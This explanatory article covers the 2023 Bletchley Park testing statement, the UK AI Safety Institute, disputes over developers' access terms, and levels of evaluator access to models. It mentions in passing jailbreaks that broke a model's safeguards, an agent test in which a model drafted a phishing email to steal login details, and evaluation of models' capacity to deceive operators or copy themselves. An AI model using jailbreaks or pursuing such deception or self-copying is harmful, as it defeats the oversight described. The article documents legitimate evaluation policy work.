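# The Bletchley Park agreement on government testing of frontier AI models before release

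## Why governments wanted to test AI models before release

The Bletchley Park agreement is a voluntary arrangement between governments and AI companies to work together on testing new AI models before and after release. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced it on 2 November 2023 at the end of the AI Safety Summit, a two-day meeting that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, called it a "landmark agreement". The text is a short statement that Britain published as chair of the meeting, and it has no legal force. The British government expected its AI Safety Institute (AISI), which it launched the same day, to lead the work.

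### What testers look for, and when

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. In 2023 that meant the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and each new generation pushes older models out of the category. "General-purpose" is the important part. Nobody builds such a model specifically to do chemistry or write software. It picks up those abilities while training on an enormous quantity of text, and its developer finds out what it can do largely by trying it. (The label is a loose one. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper for AISI, officials conceded that the term was contested, and they let the institute look at narrower systems too where the potential for harm was high.)

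An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse or block harmful requests. To find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon, a tester might ask it questions that would stump an amateur, have specialists mark the answers, and compare them with what the amateur could have found without the model. To test the safeguards, the tester repeatedly rewords a forbidden request to see whether the model will comply. The AI Security Institute ran both kinds of test on publicly available models in April 2024. Its *Fourth progress report* (2024) reports that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, worked on these models.

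The founding paper set out four areas for AISI's early evaluations:

- abilities that would help an attacker, in cybercrime, biology, chemistry or persuasion;
- effects on society, such as bias, psychological harm and damage to democracy;
- the strength of a system's safeguards and security;
- loss of control, meaning a model's capacity to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to human attempts to intervene.

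The government's definition of an evaluation expressly excluded a pass/fail test, so evaluations do not certify a model. Officials also worried about an "evaluation-capability gap", where evaluators underestimate what a system can do. If a tester gets a model to write a working cyberattack, that shows the model can do it, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence that it can't, because someone with a better prompt or more time might succeed.

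When a developer releases a model, it gives up much of its control over who uses the model and for what. If testers find a fault beforehand, the developer can retrain the model, tighten the filters or hold the model back before the public encounters the fault. After release, a company that runs the model on its own servers can still patch or withdraw it, but by then people have used it for days or months. A company that publishes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make it work, does not have that option. Anyone can copy the weights, run the model on their own machines and train the safeguards out of it, and nobody can recall the copies. Testing an open-weight model can therefore change what the public gets only if it happens before release.

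The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* included open-source models among those the AI Safety Institute (AISI) would prepare to test before launch. Testing after release is also useful, because some harms to society show up only in usage data and incident reports, which do not exist until people start using the model.

### Who was testing in 2023

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it. He was speaking at the Royal Society in London, a week before the summit. He objected mostly to the companies' incentives, because they were competing to build the best models quickest, and he said the public should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He also argued that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. One practical reason is that a tester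 who asks a model about weapons has to know whether the answer is right, and some of that knowledge is secret.

Sunak overstated the case slightly. ARC Evals, a non-profit group, had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, to examine systems before release. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) noted in its first progress report that ARC Evals looked at whether the systems could replicate and adapt on their own. But that was a single question, and ARC Evals depended on the companies' cooperation. AISI's founding paper stated the complaint more carefully. It said that a few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, that most of this work happened inside the companies, and that neither governments nor anyone else outside could verify the results.

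The British government could not have done the testing itself at the start of summer 2023. When Ian Hogarth arrived at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that June to chair the new taskforce, only one of the department's roughly 1,500 civil servants was a frontier AI researcher. He was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join in April.

The government also had no legal right to see a model before its developer released it, and Sunak did not want to rush into a law that would give it one. At the Royal Society, he asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. He had a point, because a legal duty to pass a test requires an agreed test, and none existed in 2023. But without a law, the government had to rely on the goodwill of the companies whose models it proposed to test. Sunak seems to have regarded this as temporary.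 Bracknell News reported that at the close of the summit he said "binding requirements" would probably be necessary, but that for now it was better to move quickly without laws.

### The Taskforce and the promise of access

The British government had announced its taskforce in April 2023, with £100 million in funding. It was first called the Foundation Model Taskforce, and risk was only part of its brief. In a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2023), ministers told Parliament that the money would help the country adopt the next generation of safe AI. On 7 September they changed the taskforce's name to Frontier AI Taskforce to make its role in evaluating risk explicit.

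Hogarth hired quickly. By the September renaming, the team had more than 50 years of combined experience in frontier AI, and by 30 October Hogarth (2023) put the figure at 150. Combined years of experience can make a young organisation look stronger than it is, but the team did grow, and by May 2024 it had over 30 technical researchers. Its advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

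These researchers needed models to test. On 12 June 2023, Sunak announced in *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. The access was meant to help the government build better evaluations and understand the systems' risks and opportunities. He did not specify the terms of access. A week later, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) said it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share.

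The promise of early or priority access was ambiguous. Early access would naturally mean that testers saw a model before the public did, but priority access could mean only being first in line for a model already on sale. Official descriptions of the promise then varied. In September the Taskforce wrote of "deep model access", and in October Sunak spoke of "privileged access" that the companies had already granted. AISI's founding paper in November used "priority access" and dropped the word "early". Officials may simply have been careless with a slogan, but nobody outside could have worked out from these phrases what a company owed the testers. By early 2024, how much access testers should get was openly disputed.

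### The two days of the summit

About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended the summit. It produced two main documents, which are easy to confuse, partly because the British government called both "landmark".

On 1 November the countries present agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement about the opportunities and risks of frontier AI that committed them to build a shared scientific understanding of those risks. Twenty-eight governments signed it, according to the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The Inquirer's *At UK’s AI Summit developers and govts agree on testing* reports that Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister of science and technology, signed for China. Some of Sunak's MPs had criticised him for inviting China. He answered that no serious strategy for AI could leave out one of the leading AI powers.

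The testing agreement came out of a smaller session the next day, for which the British government chose what it called countries "with shared values". VOA listed the United States, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and Australia among the participants. The heads of the leading AI companies also took part. The session produced "Safety Testing: Chair's Statement of Session Outcomes", which the government announced separately in *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. China had signed a description of the risks but had no part in the arrangement for checking models against them. Reuters reported that its representatives did not take part in the second day and that it was not on the list of countries joining the testing work.

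Some participants wanted to go much further than voluntary testing. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records several suggestions without saying who made them. Several people thought the voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory basis. Another proposal was that governments should, in certain circumstances, presume a model dangerous until someone had proved it safe, which would create "gates" for it to pass before deployment. Another was that governments should test earlier, during the training run. Participants also debated open-source models, weighing safety risks against innovation and transparency. They left all of this for later summits, which South Korea and France had agreed to host.

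### AISI, its limits and its changes of name

AISI was the Taskforce, renamed and made permanent. Hogarth stayed on as chair and the research team became its core, while the Taskforce's work on using AI in public services moved to other parts of the department. Its mission, according to the founding paper, was to "minimise surprise" when AI advanced faster than Britain or the rest of the world expected. The government initially asked it to evaluate advanced systems, do basic safety research, and pass information between governments, companies and the public. Ministers promised to keep its annual funding at the 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, as long as it could show a continuing need.

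According to the institute's founding paper, AISI "is not a regulator". It would not declare any system safe or be responsible for decisions about release. If its testers found something alarming in an unreleased model, they could tell the developer and ministers, but they could not stop the launch.

AISI also could not be sure of getting the frontier models it needed for its evaluations. The government wrote only that it "will seek" to have the companies extend to the institute the access they had pledged to the Taskforce. In statements for the launch, senior figures from seven developers, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Nick Clegg of Meta, applauded AISI's creation or said they looked forward to working with it, but none mentioned handing over a model before release. In its summary of the summit, however, the government welcomed "commitments" from the companies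 to hand over models before release.

The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute at the same time, and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, said the two institutes would work "in lockstep". Both have since changed their names.

AISI became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, keeping its initials. The Labour government that had replaced Sunak's announced the change in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, which also added a team on criminal misuse and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. In a written statement to the UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), technology secretary Peter Kyle said the new name reflected the priorities the team had always had. That is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, which included biased outputs and discrimination among the things to evaluate. The change probably mattered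 less for frontier testing, since weapons and cyberattacks remained central to the institute's remit and Kyle said it would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

The American institute is part of the Commerce Department. On 3 June 2025, Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (US Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). The new name dropped the word "safety", but the center kept its testing role. NIST (2025), the federal standards agency that houses the center, described it as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI systems.

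The center was renamed a second time in 2026. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) still used the old name on 21 July, but by 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the new one, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. President Donald Trump wants people to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes that campaign. The center formally remained a division of the Commerce Department, but the White House was reportedly planning to take in three of its senior officials, and by November its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

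## What the statement of 2 November 2023 says

The testing statement is about 800 words long. In it, governments and AI developers acknowledge that new frontier models should be tested before and after release, but no developer commits to giving anyone a model to test. British ministers began describing the statement in much stronger terms the same day. Much of the later argument about whether companies broke their word comes from the difference between those descriptions and the text.

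The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is a chair's statement, in which the host of a meeting reports what the participants concluded. The government's PDF version is headed "Statement by the Chair", has no space for signatures, and finishes with the word "ENDS", as press releases do.

### Who took part

The opening sentence lists the European Union and ten countries: Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the seven members of the G7, a group of rich democracies. A footnote extends the words "governments" and "countries" to international organisations acting within their powers, so what applies to governments in the statement also applies to the EU.

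The statement then lists the leaders of ten companies. Eight are American: Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, the start-up Inflection AI, Elon Musk's xAI, and Amazon's cloud-computing arm, Amazon Web Services. Mistral AI is French. Google DeepMind is a London laboratory that belongs to Google, so the list contains nine separate businesses.

Reports differ on how many governments agreed to the statement. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) counted 27, including China and India, although the statement lists neither. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, counted 28. Both probably confused the testing statement with the Bletchley Declaration.

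Reports usually gave the number of companies as eight, as in Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit a ‘historic moment or largely symbolic* (2023) and a briefing by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, names nine, which are the official ten without xAI. Counting Google and Google DeepMind as one company reduces the nine to eight.

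xAI was there, however. The Inquirer put it among the companies that attended sessions on the second day. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023), a British technology site's report from the same day, also included it among the companies that had granted Britain access to their technology. Nobody seems to have explained the omission publicly.

Nobody signed the statement, so the list in its opening sentence, which includes xAI, is the only official evidence of who took part.

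### What each side undertook

In the opening sentence, the participants "have recognised the importance of" bringing governments and developers together to collaborate on testing. On its web page for the document, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the UK government makes the stronger claim that the countries and companies "have agreed to collaborate". In the statement itself, the participants also announce a "shared objective" of supporting public trust in AI safety and note that evaluation is technically difficult. They then "acknowledge" five points, which contain most of the substance.

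| Who | Wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | "have responsibility to" | Devising and conducting safety tests, and finding technical ways to reduce risks and fix vulnerabilities |
| Companies that deploy models, and users | "have responsibility for" | Using the systems safely |
| Governments | "recognise their increasing role" | Seeing that outsiders evaluate the frontier models developed in their countries |
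| Governments | "plan, depending on their circumstances" | Investing in public testing and safety research |
| Governments | "will plan to" | Sharing results, exchanging staff, and working towards common methods and standards |
| Britain | "has launched" | AISI |
| All participants | "shared ambition" | Working together to put the outcomes of the session into practice |

Britain's entry is the only one that records something already done. The other governments mostly plan to act, or "will plan" to, a wording that puts the planning itself in the future.

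Under the statement, developers are responsible for testing their own models through "evaluations, transparency, and other appropriate measures". They were already testing their models, and Sunak had called the summit partly because he thought this was not enough. Transparency is the closest that the developers' part of the text comes to access, and a company could reasonably claim to be transparent if it published an account of its own tests.

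The statement makes governments responsible for ensuring that outside testing happens. The tests should cover dangerous capabilities, especially in national security and public safety, and "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed". A developer that releases a frontier model without outside testing therefore acts against a principle that its own leaders acknowledged. But testing before release requires access to the model, and the statement does not specify who must provide it or how governments will obtain it.

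Not everyone at the summit put the same weight on testing before release. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that nobody could test complex algorithms exhaustively, the Inquirer reported. She considered it most important that developers act swiftly when problems occur, both before and after a model goes on the market.

The companies come closest to a promise in the final paragraph, where they and the other participants express the ambition to "work collaboratively to put into practice the outcomes of the session". One of those outcomes was that outside tests should happen before deployment. Refusing all access before release would be hard to reconcile with that ambition, although the ambition is weaker than a commitment.

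### Models "developed within their countries"

The governments' role in outside testing applies to frontier models "developed within their countries". For most of the companies on the list, that country is the United States. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, told MPs in December 2023 that "the vast majority of these companies are based in America" (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). On the most natural reading, Britain's role covers Google DeepMind, and France's covers Mistral.

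The text does not define "developed within". It could refer to where a company has its headquarters, where its researchers work or where the computers that train the model are located. For a company like Google DeepMind, which is based in Britain and has an American owner, the country could depend on which meaning is used.

The statement includes several qualifications. Governments are to act "in accordance with their locally applicable legal frameworks", which differed between countries. UKTN noted that President Joe Biden had signed an executive order days earlier that required developers to share safety results with the American government. Britain had no equivalent. Governments are also to work with others that have "aligned interests and relevant capabilities", but only "as appropriate". This is how AISI could test an American model with the US government's approval, provided that government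 considers it appropriate.

The text then adds a reservation for countries where companies deploy a model. The governments' role at home is "without prejudice to" the responsibilities and powers of those other governments to protect their citizens against critical risks. This legal phrase means that the clause neither reduces nor extends the powers a government already has. Britain could therefore still restrict a dangerous American product, or pass a law on AI, without contradicting the statement. But in November 2023 it had no power to demand an unreleased model, and the reservation did not give it one.

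The passage on results gives countries of deployment something more concrete. Governments "will plan" to share the outcomes of evaluations with countries where the model "will be deployed". The future tense suggests that these countries could receive the findings before release. However, they would receive another government's conclusions, and only where sharing is safe, secure and appropriate, which the government holding the results would presumably decide.

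The statement allows Britain to test American models and encourages governments to cooperate, but it assigns the main role to the country where the developer builds the model. This was a modest result for Britain, the host, which wanted to test American models. The division of roles became much more important in September 2026, with the American request to keep new models from British testers.

### What the text leaves out

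Anyone who wanted to run a test on the basis of the statement would have had to settle nearly all the practical questions first.

- Which models count? The text refers to "frontier" models and "the next generation" without giving a threshold for either. Axios remarked at the time that it was not clear which models would face testing, or when.
- Which version would testers see? Developers keep changing a model until release, and findings about an early version may not hold for the one the public gets.
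- How long would they have? A developer that handed over a model the evening before launch would have provided it before deployment.
- Would the safeguards be on? Testers who want to know what a model is capable of need a version that does not refuse their questions. Testers who want to know how well the refusals hold need the version that customers will use.
- What would the developer tell them about how it built the model, or about the results of its own tests?
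- Who would keep the findings secret? An unreleased model is a commercial secret, and a detailed account of how it helps with a weapon is dangerous in itself. The text deals with sharing between governments but has no rule on confidentiality towards the developer, or on publication.
- What happens after a bad result? Nobody has to delay the release, fix the fault or even reply to the testers.

Most of these terms would have been out of place in a leaders' statement. Lawyers and engineers normally work them out afterwards, company by company, and a text that tried to fix them for 21 participants would probably never have appeared. But the statement does not commit anyone to working them out. The governments plan to develop shared methods with each other, but the statement includes no plan for them to negotiate access with developers.

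### How ministers described it

In his closing speech, Sunak said that governments and companies "will work together" on testing new models before release. He also set a slightly earlier deadline for AISI's first milestone than the published text does. Under the published text, AISI is to have its evaluations ready for the coming wave of models, "including those which will be deployed next year". Sunak said AISI would be ready to assess them "before they are deployed next year". Testing a model after its launch could therefore meet the published milestone but not the one in the speech.

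Sunak's remarks differ more from the testing statement on access. He welcomed "the agreement of the companies here today to deepen the privileged access" that Britain had to their models. The testing statement does not mention privileged access, or Britain's access in particular. Sunak had used the same phrase a week earlier, so he was presumably building on the June promise by Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It is unclear whether "the companies here today" meant those three or all ten. If he meant all ten, he was including some that had never publicly granted Britain such access.

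Yet in the same speech he said the partnership was "based around a series of principles which set out the responsibilities we share", which is a fair description of the text.

The UK government's press release mixes careful and bold language in the same way. Its opening lines say that governments and companies "agree a plan". Further down, it says the two sides "recognised" that each has a crucial role, and agreed that governments have a role in seeing that external testing occurs. The release quotes only two company leaders, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and neither mentions supplying a model. Some governments also sounded cautious. Germany was "interestedly taking notice" of the founding of AISI, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, warned that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

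The Chair's Summary, the UK government's account of the whole summit, was published the same day and goes much further than the testing statement. According to its introduction, the countries and companies "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. The term "state-led" does not appear in the testing statement, under which governments only have to see that somebody external does the testing. Later, the companies agree to "support the next iteration of their models to undergo appropriate independent evaluation and testing". The summary also contains the passage welcoming company "commitments" to let AISI test models before deployment, and it extends these to cover work with other countries' institutes, including the American one. It refers readers to the testing statement for the plan, but that statement contains none of these undertakings.

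On 9 November Paul Scully, a junior technology minister, gave MPs the stronger version in a written statement, which a colleague repeated in the House of Lords, according to the UK Parliament record. The published text repeats the passages on company support and commitments almost word for word, and lists among the summit's results "a joint agreement for frontier AI models to be tested" before and after launch.

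Donelan spoke in the Commons the same day. According to the official record, Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), she told MPs that the government had secured an agreement on "Government-led testing pre-deployment of the models", and called it a "game changer". When the Conservative MP Luke Evans asked how soon there would be tangible results, she assured him that "there will be pre-deployment testing" of the models due within the next six months, although no minister could guarantee that without the developers' cooperation.

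Matt Rodda, speaking for Labour, asked how the government would compel a new company with advanced capabilities to join a voluntary scheme, and whether anything could stop an existing participant from deciding to stop cooperating. Donelan answered neither question directly. She replied that the agreement was "monumental", that a bill would take about a year and that the next models would arrive in six months. Sunak made the same argument. Hughes (2023), in *UK AI Safety Summit*, quotes him as saying that governments had to keep up "before you start mandating things", but a lack of time to legislate does not make a voluntary arrangement more reliable.

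Donelan repeated the claim to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 13 December. An MP told her that some Harvard academics worried that a few clever libertarians with little regard for democracy controlled the technology companies. She disagreed, and offered as proof that the companies had "voluntarily signed up to that landmark agreement" and would let others test their models before release. Nobody had signed anything, though she may have meant "signed up" loosely.

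The minister was also asked that morning, six weeks after the summit, whether the testing announced there had begun. She said that AISI had evaluated some earlier models but none of the next generation, because those were not ready. Although she had called the agreement monumental, she later listed "access and transparency to enable us to do evaluations" among the things companies still "need to do more of".

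Outside commentators often described the agreement as the ministers had. The Carnegie Endowment described a "joint commitment" to test the safety of advanced models before release, and Taylor Wessing told clients that the companies would "allow regulators to review their products" before launch, although AISI was not a regulator. Others were more careful. UKTN could not tell whether the agreement was voluntary or binding, and *AI Safety Institute will make UK a ‘global hub’, Rishi Sunak says* (Landi, 2023) reported that it was "currently voluntary".

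### Whether the companies made a promise

In 2024, after reports that some developers had not given AISI access to their models before release, people who followed AI policy argued online about whether those companies had broken a promise. Some thought the companies had verbally agreed to pre-release testing and that everyone present had understood it that way. Others read the published text and found only principles in it.

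Some evidence suggests that the companies made a promise. Sunak said in his speech, at a summit their leaders were attending, that the companies had agreed to deepen Britain's access to their models. The Chair's Summary and the written statement to Parliament both refer to "commitments", and the government would have taken a considerable risk by inventing commitments from some of the world's richest companies. Three of the companies had already promised access in June, which also made the claim plausible.

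People outside the government also had this impression. Axios reported that Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, one of three civil society representatives at the summit table, praised the "pre-deployment testing commitments", though the phrase is the reporter's. In the Commons, Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the science committee, spoke of the "access to the frontier models that the summit agreed", according to Hansard. One participant in the online arguments recalled hearing from many people in AI policy, some of them at AISI, that the companies had made such commitments, which is hearsay but consistent with the other accounts.

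The companies also did not publicly deny making a promise. If officials were wrongly telling Parliament that a company had promised to hand over its models, the company could easily have corrected them. Those who believed there was a promise thought the developers would surely have denied it when journalists asked about missing access.

The sceptics reasonably answered that a company negotiating access with a government has little reason to contradict the prime minister in public, especially when he is giving it credit for being responsible. Sunak had staked a lot on the summit and had a strong incentive to describe its results generously. The companies would therefore probably have stayed silent whether or not they had promised anything.

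The wording of the testing statement also supports the sceptics. Governments and companies could have included an undertaking to supply models, but the published text contains none, even where one would naturally appear. The omission is probably deliberate, given how carefully the statement is worded elsewhere, with phrases such as "plan", "will plan to" and "as appropriate". The company leaders quoted by the UK government for AISI's launch were similarly careful. Adam Selipsky of Amazon Web Services was "committed to collaborating" and Brad Smith of Microsoft to "supporting the new Institute", but neither commitment covers a particular model or date.

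Even the Chair's Summary leaves room for doubt. It is the British government's account of what others agreed, and a company could say that it had supported "appropriate independent evaluation" by hiring a private tester. The passage about working with AISI to allow testing before deployment is harder to reconcile with the view that the companies agreed only to principles. If that view is right, British officials overstated what they had heard when they wrote the summary that day.

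People arguing online also disagreed about what a company owes to those who have misunderstood it. Some thought that a developer that knows officials are relying on a promise it never made has a duty to say so, and that staying silent to keep their goodwill is a separate fault. Others replied that nobody can be responsible for rebutting every mistaken claim about them. The duty seems stronger here than with an ordinary rumour, since the claim came from a government and concerned the safety of the company's own products. But failing to correct a misunderstanding is different from breaking a promise, and critics who treat them as the same make it easier for the companies to dismiss both charges.

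No public record of the testing session can settle the matter. The government published summaries of three roundtables from that day, also under the title *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), but they cover AI's future over the next five years, international collaboration and the uses of AI for good. They don't include what the company leaders said about handing over models.

Some of the companies probably said something, at Bletchley or in the talks beforehand, that officials could honestly take as agreement to testing before release. The two sides are much less likely to have agreed on terms. If they had, ministers would have had good reason to publish the terms, and Donelan would have had less reason to be asking for access in December. A company that refused to let AISI see any model before launch would be going back on even an oral agreement without terms. But without terms, no one could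 say whether a company that offered three days with a restricted version had kept its word.

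## The dispute over access terms in early 2024

In early February 2024, three months after the summit, the Financial Times reported that AI developers had asked the British government for some of the terms that the testing statement had left out. They wanted to know what AISI hoped to achieve with its tests, how long the tests would take and what would happen if it found a fault. Gale (2024) summarised the story for China Daily in *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* and wrote that the companies also wanted AISI to work faster. People close to the companies pointed out that the law did not oblige any company to change or delay a product because of AISI's tests.

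The questions were reasonable, because companies plan launches around dates and a test of unknown length could delay a launch by an unknown amount. But a company also puts pressure on a tester when it asks for faster testing while people close to it tell a newspaper that it can ignore the results. The sources were anonymous, so it is hard to know which companies were impatient and which only wanted a timetable.

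Gale also reported that Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, had replied on LinkedIn. Hogarth wrote that the companies had agreed to government testing before release and that AISI was now doing it. He had made the same point in a progress report a few days earlier. His reply defended AISI's right to test, which the companies had not disputed, but did not answer their questions.

A government spokesperson said that testing was under way and that AISI would share its findings with developers "as appropriate". If it found risks, the government would "expect them to take any relevant action ahead of launching". The spokesperson did not explain what counted as relevant action or who would decide.

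DSIT presented *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) to Parliament the same week. According to the document, if AISI found a potentially dangerous capability, it would, "where appropriate", discuss safety measures with the developer and work with the government's existing risk managers and regulators. The document sets out no further step if the developer then does nothing, even though officials warned in it that commercial incentives might not always match the public good.

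MPs could not find out whether developers were meeting the government's expectation. On 17 April Greg Clark, chair of the science committee, asked Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, whether AISI had seen the models that developers were about to release, and whether they had changed any at its request. Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2024) records her reply that she could not say which models AISI was testing, because that was "highly commercially sensitive", but that the government was committed to holding developers to account. Reports that some developers had not given AISI access appeared that spring. Ministers have kept to the policy of not naming the models. In January 2026 Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister, told an MP that the government gives no "running commentary" on the models it can access, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*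 (2026).

### What AISI had begun

Hogarth's third progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (2024), published on 5 February, announced that AISI had started testing leading companies' models before release, but did not name the models. Donelan had told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 13 December that the next generation of models was not ready to test, so the work had presumably begun in the eight weeks between. AISI then had 23 technical researchers and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year.

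Four days later the AI Safety Institute (2024) published its first account of its methods. It described four, and illustrated them mostly with work prepared for the Bletchley summit:

- **Automated question sets.** These are quick and cover a lot of ground, but shallowly. AISI gave a series of language models 101 questions on microbiology and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.
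- **Red-teaming.** Specialists spend time with a model, looking for dangerous abilities and trying to break its safeguards. Working with a company called Faculty AI, AISI found that basic prompts defeated one model's safeguards immediately. More sophisticated attacks took a couple of hours.
- **Human uplift studies.** Researchers compare what people can do with a model and what they can do with existing tools such as web search.
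- **Agent tests.** Researchers give a model tools and a goal, and see how far it gets alone. In a demonstration with METR, formerly ARC Evals, an agent told to steal a student's login details researched him and drafted a convincing email, but could not finish setting up an account to send it from.

Some of this early work fell short of the method. AISI worked with the security firm Trail of Bits to study whether language models made cyberattacks easier for a novice, and concluded that they might help with a limited number of tasks. The study relied on experts' judgements and had no comparison group of people working without a model. AISI acknowledged this, and said it had meant the summit demonstrations to show policymakers the state of the field.

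The account partly answered the companies' first question, about what AISI was trying to do. AISI could not test every model, so it chose those it thought most likely to be dangerous, based on the computing power used in training and how widely people would be able to use them. It kept the details of its methods confidential to stop anyone manipulating the results. This was a good reason, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model on the answers, and the score then means very little. AISI therefore could not tell the companies some of what they asked without making its tests less reliable.

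AISI gave no durations. It said it would provide feedback on faults "without any representations or warranties as to its accuracy". It also described the Bletchley outcome more cautiously than its chair had on Monday, calling it a "principle" that the institute was now putting into practice.

Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests* named Google's Gemini Ultra as one of the unreleased models. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) confirmed this, citing three people with knowledge of the matter. Two of them said the test had found no significant new risks. That is mildly reassuring, but hard to weigh without knowing how long AISI had or which version it tested. Geoffrey Irving, by then AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that the science of evaluations was not strong enough to rule out all risks.

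### What "access" can mean

The British government had not been sure what access to ask for. When Sunak announced "early or priority access" in June 2023, officials had negotiated those words with the companies, but not the technical details. According to TIME, they then asked for the models' weights, and the companies refused outright. The weights are a company's most valuable property, and giving them to one government would have made it harder to refuse others, including undemocratic ones. Officials soon realised they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, so they dropped the request and privately admitted it had been a mistake.

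Testers' access to a model can range from a chat window to a copy of the weights, with several levels in between. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to the model into "black-box", where testers see only inputs and outputs, "grey-box", where they see or adjust some of the workings, and "white-box", where they see everything. It treats information about the model and time with it as separate matters.

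To query the finished model, the tester sends questions over the internet to a model on the developer's servers and reads the answers. This is a fair test of what an ordinary customer could get and of whether the safeguards hold against the attacks the tester tries, but a poor test of what the model could do without those safeguards. If the model does not explain how to grow a virus, it may be refusing, it may lack the knowledge, or the tester may have asked badly. Testers can also try only a tiny fraction of the possible questions.

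The developer risks little beyond a leak about an unreleased product. The tester risks more because the developer can watch the tests. A company that saw AISI's questions could adjust its model to pass, and it would also learn any state secrets the questions contained. TIME described a compromise in which the companies agreed not to log the tests or make individual testers identify themselves, and AISI agreed not to enter anything classified. Its testers asked about harmless viruses instead of dangerous ones, reasoning that a model able to design advanced experiments with one could do so with the other. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (May 2024) reported that testers who got access usually got this kind of access.

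Developers can give testers a version with reduced safeguards by supplying a "helpful-only" model, which they have not trained to refuse harmful requests, and switching off the filters around it. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the AI Security Institute in October 2024, said testers needed this version as well as the one customers would get. If the helpful-only model can guide a novice through a dangerous procedure and the public one refuses, safety depends on the refusals, and it is worth spending days trying to break them. The refusals matter less if neither model can provide that guidance.

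AISI also wanted to fine-tune models, which means training them a little further on examples the tester chooses. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss, and it matters most for models that customers will also be able to fine-tune. Charnock and colleagues class it as grey-box access, along with seeing the probability a model gives each possible next word. Those probabilities let a tester measure performance more precisely with fewer runs.

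This access is riskier for the developer. A dishonest tester could use a helpful-only model for a cyberattack. A leaked account of how someone got past the filters could help others do the same. Even the probabilities are a risk, since researchers have used them to work out details of a model's size and design.

Testers who know which dangerous subjects were in a model's training data know what to look for, and those who have the developer's own test results can see whether a low score reflects the model or a badly built test. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought it was very hard to judge, without seeing the training data, whether a model might have unforeseen abilities. In *Early lessons*, AISI asked for less than that: regular technical discussions with the people who knew the model best, the results of internal tests, and an explanation of the safeguards.

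Developers may disclose very little to evaluators. OpenAI once gave METR only an assurance that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own, which was useful but which METR could not check. Developers have real reasons for caution. The recipe for the training data is a trade secret, transcripts of weapons tests can contain dangerous instructions, and an evaluator who works with several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Staff also have to gather the documents and answer the questions, often in the busy weeks before a launch.

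**Examining internal workings or weights.** While a model processes a request, it produces millions of intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers who can read and alter them may be able to tell whether a model is hiding an ability, or bring out behaviour that no question would have triggered. A developer can offer some of this access through a controlled connection while keeping the weights on its own servers. However, testers with deep access can learn enough to reconstruct parts of the model, and anyone who stole the weights would have the developer's whole product.

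Most of the evidence that this access works comes from models whose weights are already public. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had not yet tried it on closed models. At the start of 2025, AISI lacked the equipment and specialists to make much use of it anyway. "We will ask again, more intensely, if we need that access in the future," Irving told TIME.

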